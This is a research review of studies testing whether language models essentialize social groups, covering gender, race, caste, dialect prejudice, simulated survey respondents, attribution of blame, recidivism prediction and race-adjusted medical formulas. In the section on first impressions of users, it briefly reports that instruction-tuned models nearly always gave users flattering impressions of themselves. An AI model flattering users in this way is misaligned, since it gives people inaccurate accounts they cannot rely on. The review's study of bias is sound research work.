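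Some of the associations look like mistakes, though. Body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. This may reflect a confusion with gender dysphoria, a different diagnosis, either in the models or in the text they were trained on. GPT-2 also assigned coronavirus a lower probability for every transgender and gender-diverse term, for no apparent medical reason. People on both sides of the dispute should want models to avoid these mistakes, but the mistakes are weak evidence of whether a model treats gender as fixed.

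### Later models and other minorities

All 16 models had only pretraining, so we can't infer from these results how a chat assistant would answer. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) tested three chat models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2) in August 2024. They asked the models and 97 people for words that describe how society sees seven groups. The words for heterosexual people included "normal" and "natural", while those for bisexual and nonbinary people included "confused" and "indecisive". The answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 mostly followed the same patterns as people's answers.

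These answers suggest that models don't treat every category of gender or sexuality as equally natural. Calling bisexual people confused treats their sexuality as a state of mind that might pass, which is nearly the opposite of essentializing it. The insult depends on treating heterosexuality as the natural condition. But the questions asked about society's opinion, so a model could have answered accurately without being biased in the same way. The models' free writing is better evidence of what they produce by default, and in it they still described bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively and focused on their hardships.

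In *A Cracked Mirror*, the newest study to build on Hafner and colleagues' approach, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 to come across as anything from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). After three-minute chats, 1,060 Americans rated the models. The ratings followed the instructions, but less strongly than the labels implied. Models told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" scored 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. Feminine versions wrote longer replies with words like "sweetie", and masculine ones were terse. The models have clearly learned stereotypes about how men and women talk, but the experiment doesn't show whether they treat those stereotypes as inborn, because they could imitate them either way.

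### Race, religion, class and caste

There is one small direct test for groups other than genders. *Using Cognitive Psychology to Probe AI Social Bias in GPT-4* (Xu, Manasreh and Zhou, 2024) describes a plan to have GPT-4 rate social categories on six nine-point essentialism items. A companion abstract, *Using Cognitive Psychology to Probe AI Social Bias*, compares 150 responses from GPT-4 with earlier data from 161 people in the United States. GPT-4 gave less essentialist ratings than people did for race, nationality and social class. Its ratings for religion were much more essentialist than people's on both naturalness and cohesiveness (the belief that members share uniform characteristics, which is close to entitativity).

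The abstract gives no average scores and no result for gender, so we can't tell how large the gaps were. The 150 responses all came from GPT-4 answering the same questions repeatedly. They show how consistent the model was, but they aren't comparable to responses from 150 people with different opinions.

The high naturalness score for religion is still surprising, because people usually see religions as cohesive rather than natural. A high cohesiveness score would only exaggerate that pattern. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to be more careful about race and class than about religion. If so, its low scores for race may reflect caution about the topic rather than a general rejection of essentialism. An indirect test, such as a story about a child adopted into a family of a different religion from the birth parents, could help settle this.

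Caste would be an especially good category to test. Gelman gives it as an example of essentialism in people, who may treat the Indian caste system as natural and immutable although it is a social construction with a long history. The available evidence instead concerns how often different castes appear in models' writing. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) had GPT-4 write stories about birth rituals and other ceremonies in four Indian states, then compared the castes in the stories with the census. The General Castes, an official category made up mostly of higher castes, were overrepresented in every state, by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for more diverse stories removed the bias only some of the time.

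This measures which castes appear in stories, not how the model treats caste itself. GPT-4 could write every story about a General Caste family and still state that caste is not inborn. Its stories could also match the census exactly while attributing each character's temperament to their caste.

### How models explain differences between groups

Two people can agree that one group is poorer than another and disagree about why. An essentialist explains the difference by the group's nature, while others might explain it by culture or by social structure, such as laws, wages and schools. No one seems to have systematically asked models for such explanations and sorted them this way. This is a serious gap because explanations most clearly distinguish essentialism from stereotyping.

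*Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) quotes how two open models of that period, Llama 2 and Falcon, completed the claim that white people are often rich and Black people often poor. Llama 2 wrote that white people tend to be more educated, and also mentioned employment and home ownership. Falcon wrote "because of the color of their skin".

It is unclear whether Llama 2's answer is structural and whether Falcon's is essentialist. Someone who blames poverty on skin colour may mean that employers discriminate, which is a structural explanation. Someone who blames it on education may think that schools failed Black children or that Black families don't value schooling. A study would need to ask follow-up questions, such as whether the gap would remain if the two groups had grown up in the same conditions. We also can't tell from one answer per model how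 often each model would give that answer.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) collected a larger set of explanations in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*. They gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs, and asked the models to explain their choice. The models gave openly gender-biased reasons about 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Two of them more often appealed to context, as in one answer that called it "highly unlikely" that "he" referred to a nurse. That explanation sounds neutral but assumes that nurses are women, without giving a reason. Even explanations like this therefore don't show whether a model attributes the pattern to women's nature or to hiring.

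### Describing some groups as more alike

The evidence on uniformity is much better. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, built on the finding that people tend to see less powerful groups as less varied than more powerful ones. In July 2023, they had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, including stories, biographies and social media profiles. The texts were about men and women from four racial or ethnic groups in the United States, and the prompts named the group directly, as in "an Asian American woman".

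They used an encoder called BERT to measure the similarity between each pair of texts written from the same prompt. The table shows the average similarity in standard deviations from the overall mean, so a higher number means the texts were more alike.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Asian Americans | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic Americans | −0.09 | 0.04 |
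| White Americans | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and most of that difference came from texts about Hispanic Americans.

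Two stories suggest how the texts became so similar. Both were about African American men, opened with "In a world divided by prejudice", and had a hero who overcame stereotypes and inspired others. The model seems to have treated the label as the topic of the story. People mention that a character is white less often, so "White American" may suggest fewer stock plots.

Lee and Lai then used GPT-4's one-word completions to test whether the bias would appear without an encoder. They signalled race and gender with 120 first names and covered 18 activities, from playing a sport to getting to work.

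This time, no group's answers were consistently less varied. Depending on the comparison, White Americans' answers were less varied for eight to ten activities and more varied for eight to ten others. For commuting, the probability that two answers would differ was .40 for Black names and .13 for White names. For reading, it was .70 for Black names and .77 for White names. Men's answers were less varied than women's for nine activities and more varied for eight.

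The switch to GPT-4 can't explain the change, because GPT-3.5 also showed no consistent racial difference on the same task. Using group labels instead of names didn't produce a reliable difference. Lee and Lai suspect the encoder's own biases, which is possible, but the original result held with six other versions of the measure, some with different encoders. It seems more likely, as they also suggest, that having to name a sport leaves a model little room for a stock plot, whereas its stories can all be about prejudice. This would account for both sets of results.

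Lee and Lai also call the bias brittle, because most results changed when they replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts. They expected about 60 of 72 comparisons to match the originals, but only 7 did. The test was probably too strict, because few results could replicate within the paper's narrow margins of error. For sports, the plausible range of variety was .57 to .75 for Black names and .64 to .79 for white names. These ranges overlap heavily, yet the paper reports the difference as a very large effect with a very narrow margin of error. The margins are about as narrow as they would be if the researchers had treated 1,000 computer resamplings of the same data as 1,000 new observations. The lack of a consistent direction across the 18 activities is a stronger finding because it doesn't depend on these margins.

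A later study, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), found some of the same bias when it had five models describe themselves as members of various groups. Descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than those by other racial and ethnic groups, and they contained more marked words (words that statistically set a group's texts apart). Up to 10.5 per cent of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for any other group. Language switching is easier to check than the earlier study's measure because detecting it doesn't require an encoder.

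### Simulated people

Many researchers now use models to stand in for survey respondents, which is another way to test whether models treat groups as uniform. The researchers give the model a short profile, ask it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with those of real people who fit the profile.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models, including two Claude models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, treated demographics as far stronger predictors of people's attitudes than they are. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

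These numbers look like a huge exaggeration of the differences between liberals and conservatives, but they needn't be. The share of variation that a group explains is

share = B / (B + W)

where B is the variation between groups and W is the variation within them. If B is 1 and W is 9, the share is 10 per cent. If a model keeps B at 1 but reduces W to 0.5, the share rises to 67 per cent, although the groups are no further apart than before. The model has only made the members of each group more alike.

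Other studies suggest that a large part of the problem is that models understate the variety within groups. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the objects, concepts and feelings that people and a model associated with unfamiliar images. The model correctly showed little difference between social groups, but it left out much of the variation between individuals.

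*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) measured both kinds of variation together. It divided real and simulated respondents into three socioeconomic groups and calculated a silhouette score for each person:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance between a person's answers and those of their own group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. The simulated people averaged 0.19, so their answers were very roughly a fifth closer to their own group's than to the nearest other group's. The groups overlapped more in real people's answers.

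Models can also shrink differences between groups. In a Pew survey, white Americans were 20 percentage points more likely than Black Americans to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that seven of eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even when the profile stated the person's race. The models also reversed a difference between religious groups and overstated one between income groups.

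*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) may explain part of this. It compares eight models' answers with those of real subgroups in 15 waves of Pew surveys. The opinions of real people with two identities, such as older Catholics, were roughly the sum of what each identity contributes. For 75 to 82 per cent of subgroups, one identity alone predicted the models' answers better than the sum did. The models kept one identity almost at random, except that they tended to discard race and religion, even though these influenced real people's opinions most.

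People see race as one of the most natural categories, but these models often answered as though it made little difference. So the models don't always essentialize the same categories as people. Developers' efforts to prevent racial stereotypes may have taught the models to ignore race in surveys too, but none of these studies tested that.

A lack of information can also explain the loss of variety. A model told only that someone is a conservative with a middling income has no basis for giving different opinions to different people who fit that description, so its best single guess is the same for all of them. A human forecaster would have the same difficulty. But people who read the answers as a sample of conservatives will see a group whose members all think alike. The output is essentialist in the sense that it treats a trait as shared by a whole group, though it doesn't imply that the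 trait is inborn or permanent.

### Abstract wording

Word choice can also suggest that a trait is lasting. "He arrived at nine on Tuesday" reports one event, which might have been due to a fast train. "He is punctual" describes what he is like in general, which implies that he will be on time next week too. "He is a typical German" goes further and treats punctuality as a trait of Germans in general. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that "Women can't drive in the rain" presents women as a more unified group than a sentence about one woman who can't.

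Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language when behaviour fits a stereotype and more concrete language when it doesn't. For example, people might say that a German who arrives early "is punctual", but that one who arrives late "missed the bus". Describing the exception as a single event leaves the stereotype unchanged.

Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested whether models do this too. They collected 710 group-attribute pairs from Reddit users who described stereotypes that were true of themselves. Six open models, three from Llama 3 and three from Qwen2.5, wrote short texts about a person with a stereotypical attribute (a German who is always on time), its negation, or an unrelated attribute (a German who hates mice). The models wrote as a plain assistant or as one of eleven personas, such as a socialist or a baby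 boomer.

The researchers measured how concrete the words were on a scale from 1 to 5, how specific they were, and how often the text used negations. If the models shared the human habit, the stereotypical texts should have been the least concrete. This was true of the three Llama models, but the differences were small. The smallest Llama model averaged 3.07 for stereotypical attributes, 3.17 for negated ones and 3.10 for unrelated ones, and the gaps in the two larger models were no more than 0.04. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 2.99, 2.93 and 2.96 respectively. All three Qwen models used slightly less concrete words when the person defied the stereotype, the reverse of the prediction.

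Personas made little difference either. Switching from the assistant to political or generational personas never changed a model's average concreteness by more than 0.16. People usually describe their own group less abstractly than other groups, but models playing millennials described millennials about as abstractly as the other generational personas did. The personas did change the content and wording of the texts, so the models weren't ignoring the instruction.

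Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the models' texts are stereotyped in every condition because they are always fairly abstract. This goes further than the evidence, since chat models may write abstractly about everything. The Reddit comments averaged 3.35 for concreteness, compared with 3.06 for the Llama models and 2.92 for the Qwen models, but the comments were short remarks by people about themselves, while the models wrote longer descriptions of imaginary people. The more direct reading of the results is that the Llama models showed a slight bias in the direction the theory predicts, and the Qwen models showed a slight bias in the opposite direction.

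The measures may also have missed a stronger effect. Average concreteness depends on every noun, verb and adjective in a text, while the theory concerns the words that describe the person's behaviour. "Leo is a bully" contains a fairly concrete noun but conveys more about Leo's character than "Leo behaved unkindly" does. Psychologists usually sort such phrases by hand, by whether they describe an act, a state or a trait. Doing the same for the models' texts would show whether models attribute a German's punctuality to personality but a German's lateness to circumstances, such as a missed bus.

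## Do models explain what a person does by a fixed character?

Someone who knows only that a German arrived late can't tell whether he was careless or missed his bus, but people tend to assume he was careless. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, which Lee Ross described in 1977 as underestimating how much situations affect behaviour and overestimating how much people's dispositions do. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even readers who knew that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think the essay showed what the writer believed.

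This error isn't essentialism, since someone who blames the lateness on carelessness may still expect the man to grow out of it. But anyone who habitually overlooks circumstances will see traits where there are none, and if they also think traits are permanent, they will give up on people on very little evidence.

### Actor and observer

People often explain their own behaviour more generously than other people's. A student who fails an exam may complain that the exam was unfair, then say that a classmate failed because she didn't study. Malberg and colleagues built a test on this difference and gave it to 20 models in 2024. They described a controversial action and offered the model a dispositional and a situational explanation. In one version the model was the actor, and in the other it observed someone else. A model scored highest if it chose the situational explanation for itself and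 the dispositional one for the other person.

GPT-4o scored 0.18, where 0 means no difference between the two roles and 1 is the maximum. This is a small effect, since in the simplest form of the scoring, a shift from 5 to 4 on the seven-point answer scale counts as 0.20. Averaged over all 20 models, the error ranked 18th of the 30 biases in the study. GPT-4o scored much higher, 0.59, on self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame circumstances for failures.

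A low score is hard to interpret because the test measures only the gap between the two roles. A model that explained every action by character, including its own, would score 0 and look unbiased, and so would a model that always cited the situation. The actor version also requires the model to play a part, so the model's answer may reflect how people in the training text excuse themselves.

Malberg and colleagues also considered testing essentialism, which ranked 19th on their list of the biases mentioned most often in management research, but they dropped it because they saw no clear way to test it in a model. Adapting the Castro experiment would at least improve the test of attribution. A researcher could give a model an essay, state that a teacher had assigned the side it argues, and ask what the writer believes. The essay is weak evidence of the writer's beliefs, so a confident answer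 would be a mistake whichever role the model was playing.

### Responsibility and blame

Researchers have tested newer models on a related question, how much to blame people for harm. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published results for 32 models on 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. In one story, a general orders a practice strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader chooses that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates each man's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

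Grok-4.3 matched the two psychology experts' ratings most often, at 58 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing among four answers. Larger open models agreed with the experts more than smaller ones did. But the agreement rate doesn't measure the fundamental attribution error, because it doesn't show whether a model blames people too much or too little, and a model can blame the platoon leader severely without making any judgement about his character.

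The experiments on the models' internal numbers are more relevant because the features they covered include two common excuses, acting under pressure and being unable to prevent the harm. The researchers strengthened or weakened each feature inside five small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and checked whether the models' judgments of blame and responsibility changed as psychological theory predicts. Intention and duty had the most consistent effects. Freedom from pressure also mattered in all five models, though only at some layers, and the ability to prevent the harm had the fewest reliable effects.

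This might mean that small models give too little weight to what a person was able to do. However, the test was strict. It counted a question as a failure if the model's rating stayed the same on a four-level scale, and a model could have taken the excuse into account without changing its rating by a whole level.

*Actual or counterfactual?*, by Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, gives a similar hint. It tested how ten models from three companies assign responsibility to people working together. Human judgements depended on effort, both how hard each person tried and how hard they might have tried. The models relied mainly on force, and they differed from people more when the joint task failed than when it succeeded.

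Suppose two people fail to lift a piano. One is strong and barely tries, while the other is weak and tries as hard as he can, and both exert the same force. Someone who judges them by effort will blame the strong one, but someone who judges them by force will blame both equally. The second judge blames the weak man for a lack of strength that he could do nothing about that day. This is not essentialism, because it doesn't imply that he could never become stronger.

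### Effort, ability and luck

*Talent or Luck?* comes closer to the question of fixed character because it includes ability, the only one of its four possible explanations that suggests a lasting trait. GPT-4o wrote 400 short statements describing 20 successes and 20 failures in each of ten areas, such as education, sport and health care. Raj and colleagues combined these with men's and women's names from 15 nationalities, six racial groups and six religions to make about 140,000 prompts.

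When a statement was about one person, none of the three main models explained the outcome chiefly by ability, and all three cited effort more often than ability. Aya-Expanse-8B mostly attributed both successes and failures to luck and to how hard or easy the task was, and it cited ability least. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B cited effort most often, though Qwen also often attributed failures to luck. Llama consistently cited effort more than ability when it explained successes.

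Raj and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama. The 1-billion-parameter model tended to attribute outcomes to luck and difficulty, and the 70-billion-parameter model to effort and ability. The largest model also attributed failures to the person more than it did successes, which is the opposite of the paper's general pattern. The three models came from different releases, so size may not explain these differences.

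The results for groups are harder to use because they count effort and ability together. The clearest differences were between men and women. The models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and they mostly explained the results of White and Black men by circumstances. The models often blamed Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures.

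Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalized groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. This is hard to reconcile with a list in which French and German people receive harsh explanations and White and Black men receive similar ones. The significance tests don't resolve this, because each measured only whether a group's score differed from zero. Between 78 and 89 per cent were significant after correction for the number of tests, but a model that treated every group identically, giving each a score of .30, could produce a significant result on all of them.

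Some of the failure statements also include a reason for the failure. One student "missed multiple classes before her final test" and another forgot to hand in an essay, so it is natural to hold both students responsible. All groups had the same statements, so these reasons can't create a difference between groups, but they make comparisons between success and failure unreliable.

In the second setting, another person had the same success or failure. This made all three models explain the first person's failure more by effort or ability. For successes, Aya and Llama also shifted towards effort or ability, while Qwen shifted towards luck and easy tasks, most strongly when the person was East Asian.

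In several areas of life, the models gave White people more credit for success and more blame for failure than they gave East Asian people. They seem to have explained White people's results by their actions and East Asian people's by their circumstances, rather than simply favouring one group. The explanations for the two people in a pair barely differed when both were men or both were women, but differed more when one was a man and the other a woman. For example, the models attributed the success of Middle Eastern and East Asian men to luck or an easy task more often than that of Hispanic women.

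In the third setting, an observer offered one of the four explanations before the model gave its own. Naming the observer's race, religion or nationality made little difference if the observer had cited effort or ability, but it changed the model's answer if the observer had cited difficulty or luck. Raj and colleagues interpret this change as extra weight on circumstances, but by their own definition of the score it was a move towards effort and ability. It is also unclear which models were most sensitive to the observer's identity, since one analysis points to the larger models and another, for successes, points to Aya, the smallest model.

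None of these group results show which people the models treat as lacking talent. Raj and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers could repeat the analysis for ability alone.

### Character from a way of speaking

In that test, the prompts included each person's group. An influential earlier study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), did not state the group and varied only how the person spoke. The researchers gave 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standardized American English. Some were matched translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then measured which adjectives the models associated more strongly with speakers of each dialect.

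The adjectives came from a series of studies between 1933 and 2012 of how Americans described African Americans. For two of the models, the table lists the five adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans when the prompt named the group, and the five most strongly associated with the dialect when it did not.

| Model | Group named | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | Lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
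| GPT-4 | Passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | Suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Developers had trained both models on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues found that this training made the models describe African Americans more positively when the group was named, but did not remove the prejudice against African American English, so the gap between the two grew. Larger models were no less prejudiced against the dialect.

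The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. In a hypothetical first-degree murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect.

A general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't seem to explain these results. The researchers tested this explanation with other dialects and other departures from standard English, and ruled it out. A single feature of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, was enough to bring out the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features brought them out more strongly.

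"Lazy" and "ignorant" describe what someone is like, and the models applied these words without any information about what the person had done, so this is a clear case of explaining a person by character. But the study didn't test whether the models treat these traits as inborn or permanent. A model may choose the death penalty because it treats the defendant as unable to change, or because it has learned the idea that murderers deserve to die whether or not they can change.

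Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This claim compares results from two different kinds of test. People in the older studies chose adjectives for a group they knew by name, and by 2012 many of them would have known which answers were unacceptable. But when people judged a voice in a 2022 experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, they thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal and less trustworthy in African American English than in the standardized variety. A fair comparison would give people and models the same texts without naming a group.

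### First impressions of users

The 12 models in that study are now old. A later paper, *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025), studied how three small open models, two from Llama and OLMo-2, represent the person typing to them, focusing on warmth and competence. Many psychologists consider these the two main dimensions of first impressions.

Models did poorly when asked directly for their impression of a user. Deas and McKeown had each model write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then showed the model a message and asked for its impression of "me". The models nearly always gave a flattering answer, so they identified the intended trait only 48 to 57 per cent of the time, which is about chance. They did better, at 60 to 81 per cent, when asked about "the author" of a text. Versions of the models without instruction tuning did not consistently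 flatter the user, so tuning may have taught them to be polite about the user.

The models' internal numbers were more informative. Using them, a simple classifier could tell high from low warmth about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and high from low competence about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Four human raters also compared pairs of messages, and their judgements mostly matched the intended traits.

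These impressions were related to how the models treated real users. In a sample of 2,000 conversations, people whose first message scored higher on warmth and competence received better replies, as rated by a much larger Llama model. All three models also used more hedging words, such as "might", with users who seemed less competent. This doesn't prove that the impressions caused the differences, because a clear question is easier to answer well regardless of the model's impression of its author.

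Messages in African American English scored lower on competence and warmth than messages in the English typical of white Americans. The difference was much larger for competence, and it remained when the researchers compared matched versions of the same text. This fits the earlier finding about dialect, although the study didn't retest decisions about jobs and crimes.

A less troubling explanation for part of the gap is that the classifier may treat any casual spelling as a sign of incompetence, including spellings that are common in African American English online. It learned what low competence looks like from messages that the models wrote on request. The low-competence messages contained more slang and internet spelling, and when Llama had to imagine a caring but unintelligent user, it wrote about needing help with "computors". A user who gets a worse answer for this reason is no better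 off, but the remedy might be different.

Deas and McKeown looked only at the first message of each conversation. Later messages would be a good test of whether an impression is fixed. A user could open with a misspelled question and follow it with several expert ones. The researchers could then measure how quickly the competence score rises, and whether it rises as fast for a user who writes in African American English.

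### Can an offender change?

Courts had to decide whether a young offender could change, and a model that assesses offenders can answer that question in two ways. It can make a prediction from his past behaviour, such as "He has two arrests and no job, so his risk of another arrest in the next three years is above average." This allows for the risk to fall if he finds work. The model can also make a claim about his nature, such as "He is a criminal at heart, and a job won't change that," which rules out in advance the evidence that could prove it wrong.

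In *AgenticSimLaw*, Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) tested models on the first kind of question. They call their simulation a juvenile courtroom, but the data concern young adults. They used records of 1,412 offenders from a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. Each record contained 27 facts, including arrests, schooling, drug use, race and religion. Police had arrested 28 per cent of these people again within three years, and the model had to predict which ones.

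Chun and colleagues ran 100 simulated hearings for each of 16 small open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each hearing, one copy of the model acted as prosecutor, another as defence lawyer and a third as judge. The prosecutor argued that a person would reoffend, the defence argued the opposite, and each spoke three times. The judge privately recorded a prediction and a confidence level as the debate went on, then gave a verdict.

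The most accurate model, Qwen 2.5, was right 76 per cent of the time. A judge who always predicted no new arrest would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. With only 100 hearings, that four-point gap could easily be due to chance. A random forest, a standard statistical method that doesn't use a language model, also reached 76 per cent. The debates barely improved on the best results from a single prompt, although one measure of performance varied less between models. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

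Chun and colleagues also gave four commercial models 100 cases each without a debate. Two column headings in their table of counts must have been switched, because the counts match the reported accuracies only when the headings are switched back. The corrected table lets readers calculate how often each model predicted a new arrest for the 71 people who did not have one.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step | Step by step, with 30 examples |
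|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42 | 0 | 48 |
| o3-mini | 40 | 39 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 35 | 30 |

When the prompt changed, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from predicting that nearly everyone would be arrested again to predicting that no one would. If the model had a settled view of what offenders are like, its predictions should not change so easily. The zeros come from predicting "no" in every case, which also misses all 29 people whom police did arrest again, so they are not evidence of good judgement.

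The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the false alarms. The prompt for an immediate answer presented the facts as "risk factors" and asked whether they indicated high risk, without mentioning arrests or a three-year period. Someone with six arrests may well be at high risk compared with others his age and still be more likely than not to avoid another arrest. The step-by-step prompt did ask about a new arrest within three years, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still predicted one for 52 of the 100 people, when only 29 had one. These are old models, and newer ones might do better.

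The debates better show how models argue about change. IBM's Granite 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, played all three roles in the one hearing that Chun and colleagues print. The defendant was a 22-year-old man with two arrests and no job. The prosecutor repeatedly cited the arrests and said both had happened in the last five years, although the record gave no dates. The defence claimed that he had "strong potential for rehabilitation" because he was young and asked God for help. It also conceded that he had no high school degree, but the record appears to show that he had one. It never mentioned that he had not been homeless or that no adult relative had recently been in jail.

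The judge accepted that the man's age suggested potential for "growth and change", but decided that his lack of work or education did "not bode well for his prospects for rehabilitation". It predicted with 70 per cent confidence that he would be arrested again, but he was not.

Nobody in this hearing claimed that the man was bad by nature. The prosecutor argued from his record, and the judge treated change as possible but unlikely. The defence said he could change but cited nothing he had done differently since his arrests. The lawyers' arguments are weak evidence of how the model weighs a record, because their instructions determined which side they took. The judge's reasons are better evidence, although Chun and colleagues warn that such explanations may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

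The defence had little evidence to use, because the records were summaries that couldn't show whether the defendant had improved. As in the bullying test, a researcher could add evidence of change, such as a year of steady work since the last arrest, and measure how much the predicted risk of another arrest falls. The researcher could also ask the judge whether the defendant would be likely to stay out of trouble if he had a job and stable housing. If the judge predicts another arrest but answers yes to this question, its prediction rests on his circumstances. If it answers no, and doesn't lower its prediction after learning about the year of work, it is much closer to treating him as unable to change. A repeat of the experiment could also compare predictions by race, which Chun and colleagues did not do.

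## What harm can essentialist output do?

The model wrongly predicted that the man in the simulated hearing would be arrested again. In a real court, the same mistake could lead to someone being denied bail or parole. Essentialist output might also keep a person out of work for years because of an old criminal record, or change what readers believe about a group. The likely harm depends partly on how essentialist beliefs affect the people who hold them, and psychologists have found that these beliefs don't always make people more hostile.

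### When essentialism goes with prejudice

Studies that Gelman reviews found that children who essentialize race more tend to like Black children less, and that those who essentialize gender more tend to be more prejudiced against gender-nonconforming children. These are correlations, and a parent could teach a child both the essentialism and the prejudice. But experiments support a causal link. Inducing essentialist thinking made attitudes towards another group more negative in one study and led children to share less with outsiders in another.

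Essentialism can also reduce prejudice, as studies of body weight, same-sex attraction and imprisonment have found. According to the psychologist Peretz-Lange, the effect depends on which other explanation the essentialist one replaces. Someone who thinks poor people are poor by nature will pay less attention to wages and schools, and may look down on poor people. Someone who thinks gay people were born gay will reject the idea that they chose it, and may blame them less. Essentialism about disability may have both effects, leading people to blame a disabled person less but also to doubt that the person's condition can improve.

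People who see sexual orientation as inborn are often more accepting of gay people, but most of this evidence is correlational. Someone who already accepts gay people may adopt the "born that way" view because they find it a useful argument. Believing that orientation is inborn is also only one part of essentialism about sexuality. *The influence of essentialist and social constructionist notions on perceptions of “realness”* (Bartels, Le Forestier and colleagues, 2024) describes research that separates the belief that orientation is fixed from the belief that gay and straight people are fundamentally different.

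Even the belief that people are born gay or lesbian doesn't guarantee acceptance. In 2018 the governor-general of the Solomon Islands said it was not wrong to be born with a gay or lesbian inclination, but he opposed same-sex marriage and said that people choose whether to act on the inclination. Many people also think of race and gender as natural, yet racism and sexism persist.

A model that calls a trait inborn may or may not do harm, depending on the group and on what someone does with the answer. The clearest harm is a wrong decision about a particular person. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's answers with established facts.

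### Race-based medicine

Between May and August 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023). All four models repeated discredited claims about race in some of their answers. For example, all of them said that Black and white people differ in skin thickness. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended adjusting a kidney test for race, on the false grounds that Black people have different muscle mass.

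The same models did well on questions that were openly about racial essences. Nearly all answered that race is a social construct when asked about its genetic basis, and all four correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have corrected the answers on well-known sensitive topics. If so, a model can reject the idea of racial essences when asked about it and still recommend a formula that depends on that idea.

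A kidney formula uses a blood test to score how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Its 2009 version multiplied the score by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so the same test result made a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than a white patient's. A 2021 version dropped the adjustment. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, had three models from 2023 and 2024 estimate the score for 20,000 invented patients. They fitted the formula to the answers to find the multiplier each model was in effect using.

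The table applies these multipliers to a Black patient who would score 18 if she were white. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their score falls to 20.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 formula | None | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 20.9 |
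| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |

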